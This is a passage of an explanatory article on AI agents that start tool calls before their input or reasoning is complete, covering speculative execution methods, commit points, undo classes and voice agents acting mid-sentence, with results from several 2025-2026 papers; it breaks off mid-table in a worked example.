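# AI agents that act before their input or reasoning is complete

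## How an agent's turn unfolds, and where it can act too soon

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about a task, calls software tools such as a web search or a mail program, reads their results, and continues until it has an answer. In most agents, each step waits for the one before it to finish. Some newer designs call a tool while the user is still speaking, while the model is still reasoning, or while the call itself is only half written. An early action is one that starts before the agent has the complete input, reasoning or text that should determine it.

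Acting early saves time, but some early actions turn out to be wrong. An agent can discard the results of a mistaken search, but a mistaken payment or message may have lasting effects. Most of the research concerns voice assistants, where people notice delays of a second, and coding agents, whose runs can last for hours.

### The loop

A language model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request that contains a tool's name and arguments, such as a weather tool with "Paris" as the location. OpenAI's guide to function calling divides the exchange into five steps: the harness sends the model a request and a list of tools; the model replies with a tool call; the harness runs the call; the harness sends back the output; and the model gives its final answer or makes another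 call. Because the harness runs the calls, the people who build it choose when each one starts.

A turn is one stretch of model output or one utterance by a user, and a single request can take many model turns. In an example from the documentation for Anthropic's agent software, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests in its first turn and gets three failures, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth that they pass. It needed the file contents from the second turn to write the edit.

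Within a turn, the model's output is streamed to the harness, arriving piece by piece as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* describes reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls as separate blocks, with markers where each one opens and closes. For example, the block for a weather call opens with the tool's name and an empty set of arguments. The location then arrives in fragments, "San", "Francisc", "o,", "CA", and the harness receives the reason the model stopped only after the block has closed. Anthropic tells developers to join the fragments and parse them once the block closes, and warns that a response can hit its length limit in the middle of an argument.

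### One request, second by second

Suppose a user tells a voice agent, "Send the report to Dana... no, to Daniel." An agent that works in strict order might handle the request as follows. Times are measured from the end of the word "Daniel", and the durations are illustrative.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 to −1.4 | The user says "Send the report to Dana" |
| −1.4 to −1.0 | The user pauses |
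| −1.0 to 0 | The user says "no, to Daniel" |
| 0.5 | After half a second of silence, the harness treats the user's turn as over |
| 0.5 to 2.6 | The model reasons about which report and which Daniel the user means |
| 2.6 to 2.8 | The model writes a call to the contacts tool |
| 2.8 to 3.6 | The contacts tool runs and returns Daniel's address |
| 3.6 to 4.4 | The model reads the address and reasons about the message |
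| 4.4 to 4.8 | The model writes a call to the mail tool |
| 4.8 to 5.6 | The mail tool runs and confirms delivery |
| 6.0 | The agent says "Sent to Daniel" |

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 100 recordings of real speakers. In 21 of the scenarios, the speaker corrects a detail mid-sentence. In one, a traveller changes the destination from Rome to Milan, but Google's Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the traveller finished speaking.

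### Why strict order is slow

*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the usual gap between two human speakers at about 0.2 seconds. Preparing even one word takes 0.6 seconds or more, so listeners apparently begin to plan a reply before the other person has stopped. A newer study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 0.059 seconds. Gaps of 0.7 seconds or more tend to go with refusals and other unwelcome answers.

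*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets a one-second limit on response time for voice agents, above which the exchange stops feeling natural. It takes the figure from a less definite IBM paper, Miller's *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968). Miller allowed about two seconds for most replies, kept the one-second limit for things like turning a page on a screen, and called the numbers "best calculated guesses". For a command that changes a working system, Miller wanted an acknowledgement within four seconds but thought completion could take minutes. One second is therefore a reasonable target for the first response, but it is less clear that people need the finished work so soon.

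Current agents miss both targets. The latency budget is the time a designer allows between the end of the user's speech and the reply, and every step in the table uses part of it. Just waiting for silence takes half of a one-second budget. In tests with OpenAI's voice interface, Hooper and colleagues measured an average delay of 4.5 seconds for questions that needed several searches and 7.6 seconds for personal-assistant tasks on a laptop. Lin and colleagues gave their six systems tools that answered instantly, but the average time to a substantive answer still ranged from 4.25 to 10.12 seconds because of delays from the models and the network.

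When no one is waiting for a spoken reply, the delays are far longer. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, whose method guesses the next action while a slow step is still running, collected estimates of how long leading agents take over a single run:

| Task | Duration |
|---|---|
| Operating-system tasks | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Research reports from web sources | 5 to 30 minutes |
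| Building a data pipeline | 30 to 45 minutes |
| A game of chess between two agents | 1 hour |

They trace the slowness to a single rule, that each call must finish before the next can begin. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, write the rule as a formula for the total time of a run:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i + s_i)$$

Here n is the number of turns, m_i is the time the model spends on turn i, and s_i is the time that turn's slowest tool call takes, or zero if the turn has no calls. Calls from the same turn can run in parallel, so only the slowest counts. The times for separate turns are added together. For the message to Daniel, the sum is 2.3 + 0.8 seconds for the contact lookup, 1.2 + 0.8 for the mail and 0.4 for the closing sentence, which makes 5.5 seconds, counted from the end of the half-second of silence.

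Running tool calls in parallel within a turn recovers little of this waiting time. Yu and colleagues examined 212 long programming runs by Claude and by OpenAI's Codex. The average run spent 9,315 seconds (more than two and a half hours) inside tools, and parallel calls saved 54 seconds. Fewer than one turn in ten contained more than one call. The rest of the waiting falls between turns, when the model has not yet written the next call. To recover that time, a system has to start work before it is certain that the work is needed.

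*Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much earlier a tool call can start. Three conventional voice pipelines made their first correct call an average of 2.45 to 3.52 seconds after the user stopped speaking. A design that reasons during speech made its first correct call 4.37 seconds before the user stopped. Its spoken answer still came 4.39 seconds after the user stopped, because a second model had to check the prepared work against the whole request and make any missing calls. The fastest conventional pipeline took about 8 seconds to answer.

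### What may still be missing

When an agent acts too soon, at least one of four things is incomplete: the user's input, the model's reasoning, the text of the tool call, or the result of an earlier tool.

With 1.4 seconds of speech left, the user's input is "Send the report to Dana". This is a complete sentence, and nothing in it hints at a correction. An agent that acts on it has understood the words correctly but stopped listening too early.

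The model's reasoning can be unfinished even after the user has said everything. Suppose that at second 1.5 the model has found a file named "report" but has not yet considered that the file is an old draft. If the harness takes the leading candidate at that moment, Daniel gets the old draft.

While the model is still writing the tool call, the recipient field may contain only "Dan", which is the beginning of both names. With current Claude models, the harness is unlikely to have such a partial value for long because, according to Anthropic, these models send each argument only once its value is complete, in a quick burst of fragments. The call can still be missing other arguments, such as the attachment.

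A tool call may need the result of an earlier one. Here, the mail call needs the address that the contacts tool returns. Hooper and colleagues use almost the same case, in which the agent knows that it must send a message but is still waiting for the contact's details. If the agent goes ahead anyway, it has to guess the address. Guessing also hides problems that the lookup would have exposed. For example, the contact list might hold two Daniels, in which case the agent should ask the user which one to write to.

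A harness can detect when reasoning has ended, when a call is complete and when a result has come back, because each leaves a marker in the stream. Speech has no such marker, so the harness infers the end of the user's turn from silence. In the timeline, the pause after "Dana" lasts 0.4 seconds, just under the 0.5-second threshold. If the user had hesitated slightly longer, an agent that follows strict order would also have started on a message to Dana.

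### Preparing, executing and committing

The harm an early start can do depends on how far the agent goes before its input or reasoning is complete. It may only prepare, as when the model chooses the mail tool, finds the report and drafts a covering note while the user is still talking, but doesn't call the tool. Human listeners do much the same when they plan a reply while waiting for their turn to speak.

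It may also execute, meaning the tool runs. Looking up Dana's address at −1.4 seconds is early execution, and so is saving a message to Dana in the drafts folder. Saving the draft is also an example of staging, in which the harness keeps an action's effects private until it is clear whether they are wanted. If they are not, a rollback restores the earlier state, here by deleting the draft.

Finally, the agent may commit. The commit point is the moment after which an action's effects are treated as final. For the message to Dana, this is the moment of sending, so an agent that sends at −1.4 seconds has committed early. If a tool has no private place to hold its effects, such as a mail tool that delivers at once, executing the action also commits it.

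TomasuLLM, a runtime that Yu and colleagues built for coding agents, keeps these stages separate. It runs predicted calls early in private copies of the project's files, checks that the files those calls read have not changed, and then publishes the results in their original order. If a test depends on a service that has not yet restarted, TomasuLLM makes the private copy in advance but delays the run.

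Hooper and colleagues place the commit point after the user finishes speaking. Tools that only read may run at any time. The harness runs tools that change something only after it has received the last part of the utterance and the model has either paused or started a new call, which implies that the model has finished revising its earlier calls. Under this rule, the agent could prepare the message to Dana early and then change the recipient without Dana receiving anything.

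Zhang and colleagues' system cancels all unfinished early work when the user stops speaking. This keeps the agent from waiting for work it may not need, but it does not undo changes a tool has already made.

### What it takes to undo an action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by what it would take to undo them once they have run. It uses these classes as the basis for a theory of how far an agent can still adapt to a change of mind.

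| Class | What undoing takes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Nothing | Looking up a phone number |
| Exactly reversible | A second action that restores the earlier state | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A second action that leaves an acceptable state, though not the earlier one | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists at an acceptable cost | Deleting the only copy of a photograph |

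The remedy for a compensable action is called compensation, and the standard example is a refund. Zhai and colleagues call the class that changes nothing "idempotent", which can mislead because in computing the word usually describes an action that has the same effect however often it is repeated. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent in that sense, but it still changes the room's temperature.

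They also separate what is in the agent's context from what the agent has done to the world. The harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, removing every trace of Dana from the text the model reads, but this doesn't remove an e-mail that is already in Dana's inbox.

Designers disagree about which classes of action are safe to execute early. Hooper and colleagues allow only tools that change nothing, and they mark each tool by hand. Ye and colleagues also allow actions that a system can reverse from a saved copy or repair with a refund or a replacement. Their rule lets more work start early, but it depends on whoever is affected accepting the repair.

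The message to Dana shows how much depends on that assumption. Zhai and colleagues count a sent e-mail as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. That seems right for a routine sales report to a colleague. But if the report is a confidential assessment of Dana's own work, a correction repairs very little, and the same call to the mail tool is irreversible.

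## Guessing the next action while the model or a tool is still working

An agent can avoid some of its waiting without guessing. *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, 2024) describes AsyncLM, a system in which the model keeps writing while its tool calls run. When a call finishes, the harness inserts the result into the model's text. If the model is in the middle of writing another call, the harness holds the result until the model finishes writing that call. On a set of function-calling tasks, AsyncLM was 1.6 to 5.4 times as fast as a system that made one call at a time, and up to 2.1 times as fast as one that ran independent calls in parallel.

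AsyncLM runs only calls that the model has already written, so it has no wrong guesses to discard. But when every remaining step depends on a result that has not arrived, an agent has to either pause or guess what comes next.

### The Speculative Actions algorithm

Ye and colleagues took the idea for Speculative Actions from processors, which start some instructions before it is certain that the program needs them, and from speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts the next few words and a large one checks them. Speculative Actions applies the idea to whole steps of an agent's work. It pairs a slow actor, whose answers are authoritative, with a fast speculator, which guesses them. The actor may be a large model, an outside service or a person. The speculator is often a smaller model, or the same model told to reason less.

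The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. From the current state of the task, the agent works out its next tool call.
2. The harness checks whether it has already started this call on a guess. If so, it waits for the result and goes on to the next call.
3. If not, the harness sends the call to the actor. Meanwhile, the speculator makes k guesses at the answer.
4. For each guess, the agent works out which call it would make next if the guess were right. The harness starts that call immediately and records it in a cache, a temporary store.
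5. When the actor's real answer arrives, the agent returns to the first step with it.

A speculative call is one the harness starts on a guess. If it matches the call the agent turns out to need, it is a hit and the harness keeps the result; otherwise, the harness discards it.

Suppose a shop's agent queries a slow service for the number of a customer's latest order. The speculator guesses 17, so the harness starts looking up the delivery date of order 17. If the service then returns 17, that lookup is already under way. If it returns 23, the agent looks up order 23 as usual and has lost no time.

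Ye and colleagues assume that the guesses have a nonzero chance of leading to the correct next call. They also assume that the harness can run several calls at once, and that unneeded calls either have no visible effect outside the system or can be rolled back.

### How much time a guess can save

Under these assumptions, Ye and colleagues derive the running time of a long task with speculation, as a fraction of its sequential running time:

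$$\frac{E[T_{\text{spec}}]}{E[T_{\text{seq}}]} \to 1 - \frac{p}{1+p}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here p is the chance that at least one of the k guesses is right, and α and β are the speeds of the speculator and the actor, in answers per second. If each guess is right with probability q, independently of the others, then p = 1 − (1 − q)^k. For example, three guesses that are each right 23% of the time give p ≈ 0.54.

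The term p/(1+p) is the share of steps that are hits, h. It is smaller than p because the speculator makes no guesses during a hit, so the next step has no guess to use. This means h = p(1 − h), and solving for h gives p/(1+p). The other term, α/(α+β), reflects the time the speculator needs before a speculative call can start.

With p = 0.55 and a speculator five times as fast as the actor, the share of hits is 0.55/1.55, or 0.355, and the speed term is 5/6. Their product is 0.296, so the agent saves about 30% of its time. Even a perfect speculator that answered instantly could save only 50%, because the steps would run two at a time.

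The 50% figure requires both steps in a pair to take equally long, but Ye and colleagues' derivation assumes exponentially distributed durations. Two such steps that average one second each take 1.5 seconds on average when run side by side, because the harness has to wait for the slower one, so the best possible saving is 25%. The formula counts the speculative call's whole head start as saved time, even when the call is shorter than that. For exponentially distributed durations, the result is twice the true saving, so the 30% in the example should be 15%. For steps of fixed, equal length, the example gives 28%.

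Ye and colleagues also analyse a speculator that can save more time by continuing past its first guess. It guesses the answer to a speculative call, starts the next call, and drops a branch as soon as a real answer contradicts it. If the actor needs a fixed time a for one answer and the speculator needs a fixed time b, the saving over a long task is p(1 − b/a). With the same numbers, this is 0.55 × 0.8, or 44%, and the maximum saving rises to 100%. The speculator can get at most a/b steps ahead before a real answer arrives, five in this case, which limits the number of branches.

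A guess several steps ahead is useful only if all the guesses before it were right. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its predictor got the next action right 20.9% of the time, three actions in a row 2.4% of the time, and five in a row 1.2%.

### Results on real tasks

Ye and colleagues tested one-step guessing in chess. OpenAI's GPT-5 played with high reasoning effort, and the same model with low effort guessed the opponent's move while the opponent was still thinking. In five runs of 30 moves each, with three guesses per move, one of the guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. A correct guess saved little time when the resulting position was easy, since the reply would have been quick anyway. Delays at the model provider also varied from run to run.

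In a simulated online shop, the speculator guessed the customer's next message and the tool calls needed to answer it. It correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the calls, depending on the model. It needed two or three seconds, while a customer takes about 30 seconds to type a message, so a correct guess was normally ready in time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several Wikipedia searches to answer, three guesses included the correct next call up to 46% of the time. These percentages measure how often the guesses were correct and don't translate directly into time saved.

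In another experiment, the guesses took effect immediately. An actor model adjusted a Linux setting that controls how long each program runs before the processor switches to another. The actor took 10 to 15 seconds to make each decision, and a speculator changed the setting every second in the meantime. Each of the actor's decisions overwrote the latest guess.

| Configuration | Response time that 95% of requests met |
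|---|---|
| No tuning | 103.0 ms |
| Actor alone | 54.0 ms |
| Actor and speculator | 37.9 ms |

Together, the two models found the best setting in 10 to 15 seconds and spent 0.17 cents, while the actor alone took about 200 seconds and spent 2.18 cents. The speculator alone settled quickly on a worse setting. Ye and colleagues call this experiment lossy because programs ran under every guessed setting. That is acceptable when a bad guess means a second of slow performance, but it would not be for payments.

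Other teams have since run their own versions of one-step guessing, and the savings vary widely. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, Liu, Kundu and Beerel (2026) measured savings of 9.3% on customer service for a telephone company and 40.4% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. Their speculative system used three graphics processors, while the sequential system used only one.

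Chen and colleagues found that guessing the next action had almost no benefit on Terminal-Bench. At a typical model speed, it cut the median run from 229 seconds to 226. A predictor that was always right would have cut it only to 220.

The cause is a limit that Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, write as a formula. When a speculator guesses the next action while the model is working, a hit saves

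$$\min(t_{\text{tool}},\; t_{\text{model}} - t_{\text{guess}})$$

where the three times are those of the tool, the model and the speculator. If a test suite takes 60 seconds, the model reasons for five and the speculator needs one, then a correct guess saves four seconds and the agent still waits for the other 56. The terminal tasks contain many such calls, with slow tools and comparatively quick models.

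### Where the guesses come from

The speculator in Ye and colleagues' experiments is a general-purpose model that starts each task with no record of earlier ones. Agents often repeat themselves, and later systems are meant to learn from that repetition.

Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Act While Thinking*, search the logs of past runs for recurring patterns. Their system, PASTE, stores each pattern as four items: a recent sequence of tools, the tool that tends to follow, a rule for finding that tool's arguments, and a probability. One pattern predicts that after a successful web search the agent will fetch a page, and it takes the address from the first search result. Its probability is 0.9. If that fetch fails, another pattern predicts that the agent will try the second result, with a probability of 0.8. PASTE applies these patterns without calling a language model.

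The rules for arguments work because agents often copy from earlier results. In web research, 95% of the URLs that agents visited had appeared word for word in the preceding search results. In coding, agents followed 55% of their successful file edits with a terminal command, usually to run the program or its tests.

PASTE's best single guess named the right tool at most 27.8% of the time. When the computer has spare capacity, PASTE makes several guesses per step, and at least one of them matched as much as 93.8% of the time. Sui and colleagues compared PASTE with two earlier systems that speed up chains of cloud functions. In the best case, the average task took 48.5% less time, although their abstract presents this best case as the average. Over all configurations, PASTE was 1.25 and 1.32 times as fast as the two systems, or 20% and 24% less time.

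Li and colleagues give a speculator three kinds of memory that grow with every finished task. The first records how often each action follows another, with separate counts for tasks that succeeded and failed. The second stores episodes from past runs, including the speculator's mistakes, and retrieves those that resemble the current situation. The third counts repeated mix-ups between two actions and adds a warning to the speculator's prompt after three of the same kind. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly correct, with one guess per step.

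| Benchmark | Type of task | Without memory | Best result with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Using websites with images | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| ALFWorld | Simulated household tasks | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| PDDL | Planning puzzles | 17.6% | 33.8% |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA | Questions needing several searches | 20.5% | 27.5% |

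Memory helped on all six, but on four of them the speculator was still wrong more than 70% of the time. The large gains came on household tasks and puzzles, which have small, repetitive sets of actions, and most of those gains came from storing past mistakes. Li and colleagues estimated that speculation saved about 28% of the time on household tasks without memory and more than 50% with it. They calculated this by counting every correct guess as hiding one full call to the main model, not by timing live runs.

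An agent can also guess its own next action. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, comparing their predictions of their own next tool calls with predictions from smaller models in the same family. One of the agents correctly predicted its next call 25.3% of the time on search questions and 37.2% of the time in customer service. The best smaller model was right 14.7% and 25.4% of the time. Using the smaller model also took longer and needed more memory, because the computer had to hold two models and keep a separate record of the conversation for each.

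Ji and colleagues then trained the agents for both jobs with reinforcement learning, alternating between rewarding completed tasks and rewarding correct predictions. The share of exactly predicted calls rose from 29.1% to 61.2% for one of the two agents they tested and from 33.2% to 66.3% for the other. About half of each gain came from a preliminary round of training on examples.

Training slightly raised the task success rate when the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks, but lowered it when they were not. An agent trained on search questions became better at predicting its own calls in airline customer service, but its success rate on those tasks fell from 21.6% to 17.6%. In retail, it fell from 36.4% to 29.8%. Ji and colleagues measured hit rates but not how much sooner the agents finished.

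### Continuing from a guessed result

When a tool is slow, guessing its result is often more useful than guessing the next call. In Chen and colleagues' system, AOSpec, a small model drafts up to five possible results while the tool is running, and the main model starts its next step from each one. When the real result arrives, the harness keeps a continuation only if the guess behind it matches the real result character for character.

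In Chen and colleagues' recordings, 17% of tool calls lasted a second or more, and these made up 97% of all tool time. A speculator that correctly guessed only the other 83% would hide almost none of that time. AOSpec therefore ranks each guess by its probability multiplied by the call's expected length. In a comparison on two setups, this hid 60.5 seconds of tool time per run, while ranking by probability alone hid 47.6 seconds.

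Some results are impossible to guess, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model that has not finished training. For these, AOSpec predicts the command and runs it early in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the agent's files. The harness accepts the early run if the main model later writes an identical command and the files are still at the version the run started from. The speculator doesn't have to predict the calls in between, as long as none of them changes a file. This avoids long chains of guesses, which are rarely all correct, but predicting a distant command is still hard. With 32 attempts, Chen and colleagues' predictor found the right command 23.7% of the time for the next step and 7.7% for ten steps ahead.

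AOSpec saved 11.8% of total time when the main model wrote 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and 32.5% at 1,000 tokens a second. The best competing method saved 4.3% and 12.2% at those speeds. The saving grows with the model's speed because tools then take up more of the total time. At 100 tokens a second, guessing results saved 12.0%, running commands early saved 7.1%, and doing both saved 17.0%. All these figures come from replaying recorded runs at simulated model speeds.

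### Running steps out of order

In TomasuLLM, Yu and colleagues use one model to draft the agent's next tool call and another to predict what that call will return, so that the first can draft a further call without waiting. The drafted calls run early in private copies of the project and can finish long before the agent reaches them.

A predicted result only helps to draft more calls. What the agent eventually sees always comes from a tool that really ran. Before TomasuLLM uses an early run, it makes four checks:

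- The main model has now asked for exactly this call.
- Everything the call read is unchanged, including files that it looked for and did not find.
- The recorded result is complete and does not depend on things like the time of day.
- The changes that the call made can still be applied to the real project.

If a check fails, TomasuLLM discards the early run and executes the call again in its normal place. In one recorded session, it ran a syntax check on logic.js early, and the agent then edited the file. The syntax check had read the old version, so TomasuLLM repeated it. TomasuLLM could keep early runs that depended on neither the old file nor the discarded syntax check. If it predicted a call correctly but predicted the call's result incorrectly, it keeps the call and drops only the later drafts that relied on the predicted result.

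Yu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.31 times (24% less time) on 100 repairs to existing software, 1.35 times (26%) on 28 terminal tasks and 1.27 times (21%) on 18 very long programming tasks. On the long tasks, they also tested a simpler system modelled on PASTE. This system only ran the next call early, and only if that call changed nothing. Its speedup was 1.16 times (14%).

The benefit depends largely on how much time an agent spends in its tools. If tools take a fraction f of the total time, hiding all of it makes the agent at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Long tasks with less than 15% of their time in tools became 1.07 times as fast on average, and those with more than 40% became 1.60 times as fast. *SPORK* (2026), which describes another system for guessing tool calls, reports that tools take 16% of the time in customer service, 19% for general questions and 37% for difficult web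 research. Sui and colleagues found 36% for scientific questions, 50% for web research and 60% for coding. Such differences between tasks probably explain part of the disagreement between published savings.

### When a method is lossless

Ye, Li and Chen and their colleagues all describe their methods as lossless, meaning that speculation changes a run's duration but not its outcome. For this to hold, the early call must have the same arguments as the one the agent chooses, and it must run against the same files, records and services as it would have at its normal point in the run. Discarded calls must have no lasting effects. The actor must make its decisions from real results, or from guesses that proved identical to them.

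Even a correct guess can produce a stale result. Suppose an agent is cancelling one item of order 17, and the speculator correctly predicts that it will look up the order next. The harness starts the lookup before the cancellation finishes, and the lookup returns the order with the item still in it. When the agent requests the same lookup, the harness counts a hit and returns the stale result, so the agent tells the customer the wrong total. Restricting speculation to read-only actions would not prevent this error, because the lookup only reads the order.

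Ye and colleagues list a check on the resulting state among their safeguards, but their algorithm searches the cache by tool and arguments alone. PASTE's cache works the same way. AOSpec compares file versions, which would catch a similar error in a coding project, but it does not check anything outside the file system. TomasuLLM traces what each command reads and runs any call it cannot trace, such as one to a remote service, in strict order. This is safer, but it loses the time that an early call might have saved.

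Side effects are also easy to miss. Opening a message in some mail programs marks it as read, so a discarded call to "read the latest message" could change the user's inbox. Li and colleagues use a fixed list of read-only actions, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that early calls change nothing. PASTE relies on its operator to state which tools are safe, and it can limit others to a trial run. In a test of more than 20,000 speculative actions, PASTE held back all 602 that might have had side effects, and every task ended with the same result as before. This protection works only if the operator has described the tools correctly. Even a lookup that changes nothing can reveal to an outside service what the agent was considering.

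The evidence that guessing ahead leaves outcomes unchanged is uneven. Li et al. and Chen et al. replayed recorded runs, so the agent's path could not have changed. Yu et al. ran TomasuLLM live, and it solved an average of 41.7% of the 100 software repairs, the same as the sequential version. The uncertainty was ±4.3 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. An audit of 4,010 early results found none that TomasuLLM had wrongly accepted. Yu et al. also planted 20 hidden dependencies in the tools, and TomasuLLM caught or avoided all of them.

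Liu and colleagues openly give up the guarantee for speed. In their system, a small model runs several steps ahead in a copy of the environment. If the large model then chooses the first of those steps, and the whole sequence fits a pattern from past runs, the system accepts the remaining steps without calling the large model. On the telephone company's tasks, this doubled the saving from 9.3% to 18.6% without reducing the success rate. On AppWorld, it raised the saving from 40.4% to 44.9%, but the agent completed 68 of 168 tasks instead of 70.

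When Liu and colleagues accepted familiar patterns without the checks, success on the telephone tasks fell from 99.5% to 96.5%. In a separate audit, a pattern by itself predicted the agent's exact next steps only 34.6% of the time. Requiring that the small model had actually run the steps, that the large model had chosen the first one, and that at least one more step followed raised this to 90.4%. All 158 sequences that the system finally accepted in the audit left the task's outcome unchanged. An agent can sometimes succeed by a different route, so an unchanged success rate does not show that every step was the same.

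### What wrong guesses cost

A wrong guess usually costs money even when it causes no delay. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) explains that when the next step is a call to a language model, the system has to run it again with the real input after a wrong guess, and the provider still charges for the first attempt. The major providers charge three to eight times as much for the text a model writes as for the text it reads, so a long answer to a wrong guess is especially expensive.

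Ye and colleagues derive the extra cost of one-step guessing over a long task, assuming that token use is proportional to running time:

$$\text{extra tokens} = k' - \left(k' + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\right)\frac{p}{1+p}$$

The result is a fraction of the sequential total, and k′ is the number of different calls the guesses lead to. In the earlier example, with p = 0.55 and a speculator five times as fast as the actor, a single guess adds 35% to the tokens. If reaching the same p takes three different guesses, the increase is 164%, but the time saved is the same. A speculator that keeps working several steps ahead would add about 145% by the corresponding formula.

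Following only the promising guesses is cheaper. Ye and colleagues show that the best policy is to add guesses in order of confidence until the next one's expected benefit no longer covers its cost. In chess, they tried a simple version that pursued a guess only if its estimated chance of being right was above 50%. This cost less than always pursuing one guess and saved more time than always pursuing one or two.

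A similar choice is how far ahead to guess. *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (Guan, Lan and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in which a cheap model drafts several steps of a plan and a stronger model checks them all at the same time. If the third step is wrong, any work either model has done on later steps is wasted. Much of the expense comes from the prompts, because each new step sends the instructions and task history to a model again.

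The best distance to guess ahead changes even within a single task. Across 312 tasks, the number of steps up to the first mistake ranged on average from 1.60 at one point in a task to 3.53 at another. A fixed distance is therefore sometimes wastefully long and sometimes too short. Guan and colleagues trained a small model to predict how far ahead to guess, doing the training while the system was in use. With this model, the system was about as fast as with the fastest fixed setting, but its total cost was up to 30% lower and it produced up to 60% less waste.

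Speculative calls also compete with other work. PASTE runs them only on idle capacity and stops them as soon as a real call needs it. At moderate settings, it used one to three idle processor cores and 250 megabytes of memory. These limits protect the operator's computers, but an outside search engine or shop database still has to answer every wrong guess. Ye and colleagues assume that calls can run side by side, which they say holds "under modest traffic".

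TomasuLLM needs more resources because it copies the project and traces every command. Preparing and checking an early run takes 1 to 3 seconds for a call that only reads, and 8 to 12 seconds for a call that needs its own copy of the data, so very short calls are rarely worth running early. In the experiments, 42% of drafted calls passed all the checks. Yu and colleagues estimate that if fewer than about 20% passed, the system would be slower than working in order.

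TomasuLLM used about 2.1 seconds of computing time on speculation for each second it saved the user. The models that made the guesses used nearly as much GPU time as the agent itself, so a company with many waiting users might prefer to run a second agent without speculation.

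## Acting on speech before the speaker has finished

A voice agent often has enough information to make its first tool call before the user finishes the request. If someone says "Find me a flight to Seoul on Friday and a rental car at the airport", the flight search can start after "Friday". The agent still has to guess, because the rest of the sentence may change the flight request.

The idea is older than today's agents. In *Online Semantic Parsing for Latency Reduction in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Zhou, Eisner and colleagues (2022) studied assistants that translate a request into a small program and then run it. Their method predicted function calls from the words so far and ran some of them while the user was still speaking. This cut the delay by 30% to 65%, depending on how long the functions took and how many extra function calls they allowed.

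### Partial transcripts and the end of speech

Streaming transcription turns speech into text while the speaker is still talking. Zhang and colleagues' system updates the transcript every half second. The newest words are the least reliable, because the sounds that follow can change how the software interprets them. For example, the model in *Stream RAG* (Arora, Khan and colleagues, 2025) at first took "Who founded Rare Beauty in 2019?" for a question about the founder of Red Bull.

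The harness usually detects the end of a turn by combining a voice activity detector, which distinguishes speech from silence, with a time limit. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 0.8 seconds of silence. A shorter limit makes every reply faster but cuts off people who pause to think. Some systems also check whether the words sound complete. That would help when a speaker pauses after "Send the report to", but not after "Send the report to Dana", which sounds complete even if the speaker is about to add something.

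A speech model can also learn to decide for itself when to act. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Frontend-Backend Architecture for Tool Calls in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, trained a model that listens and responds at the same time. In one test, it started responding during 53.2% of the speaker's pauses without training on tool use, and 68.2% with it. They suggest adding speech with natural pauses to the training data, which had none.

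Even a perfect transcript of half a sentence can mislead, because people work out what they want as they talk. They notice a slip only after making it, as with Dana and Daniel, or they put a condition at the end, as in "I want a mechanical keyboard, under two hundred dollars". Zhang and colleagues found that when speakers gave all the necessary details in the first 70% of the recording, the agent made a correct call before the end of speech 73.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% when a detail came later. In 70.6% of the recordings where speakers explicitly changed their minds, the agent made an outdated call and then a corrected one before the speaker had finished.

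### Calls that the model can still change

Speculative Interaction Agents, a system built by Hooper and colleagues, lets a model revise its tool calls as more speech arrives. The harness sends the request in pieces and marks the last piece as final. After each piece, the model reasons briefly, then writes a numbered tool call, waits for more information, or gives its final answer. If new speech or a tool result arrives while the model is writing, the harness interrupts it, adds the new information and lets it continue.

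The model can change a numbered call by writing a new call with the same number, or withdraw it by writing a removal command with that number. In either case, the harness cancels the old call and any call that depended on its result. If the old call has already run but its result has not yet reached the model, the harness discards the result and tells the model that it won't arrive. It also keeps showing the model a list of active calls.

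Tools that only read run as soon as their arguments are available. The harness holds back tools that change something, much as a processor holds back writes to memory until an instruction is final. It releases them at the commit point, which requires two things:

1. The harness has received the final piece of the user's request.
2. The model then either writes a call with a higher number than any before it, or pauses.

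A released call may still have to wait for the result of an earlier one.

In the example of the message to Dana, suppose the harness sends the words before and after the user's pause as two pieces, and the second piece arrives while a slow contacts tool is still looking up Dana.

| The model receives or does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Receives "Send the report to Dana" | None yet |
| Writes call 1, look up Dana's address | The lookup starts, because it only reads |
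| Writes call 2, send the report to that address | The harness holds the message |
| Pauses | The message stays on hold, because the request is not final |
| Receives "no, to Daniel", marked as final | None yet |
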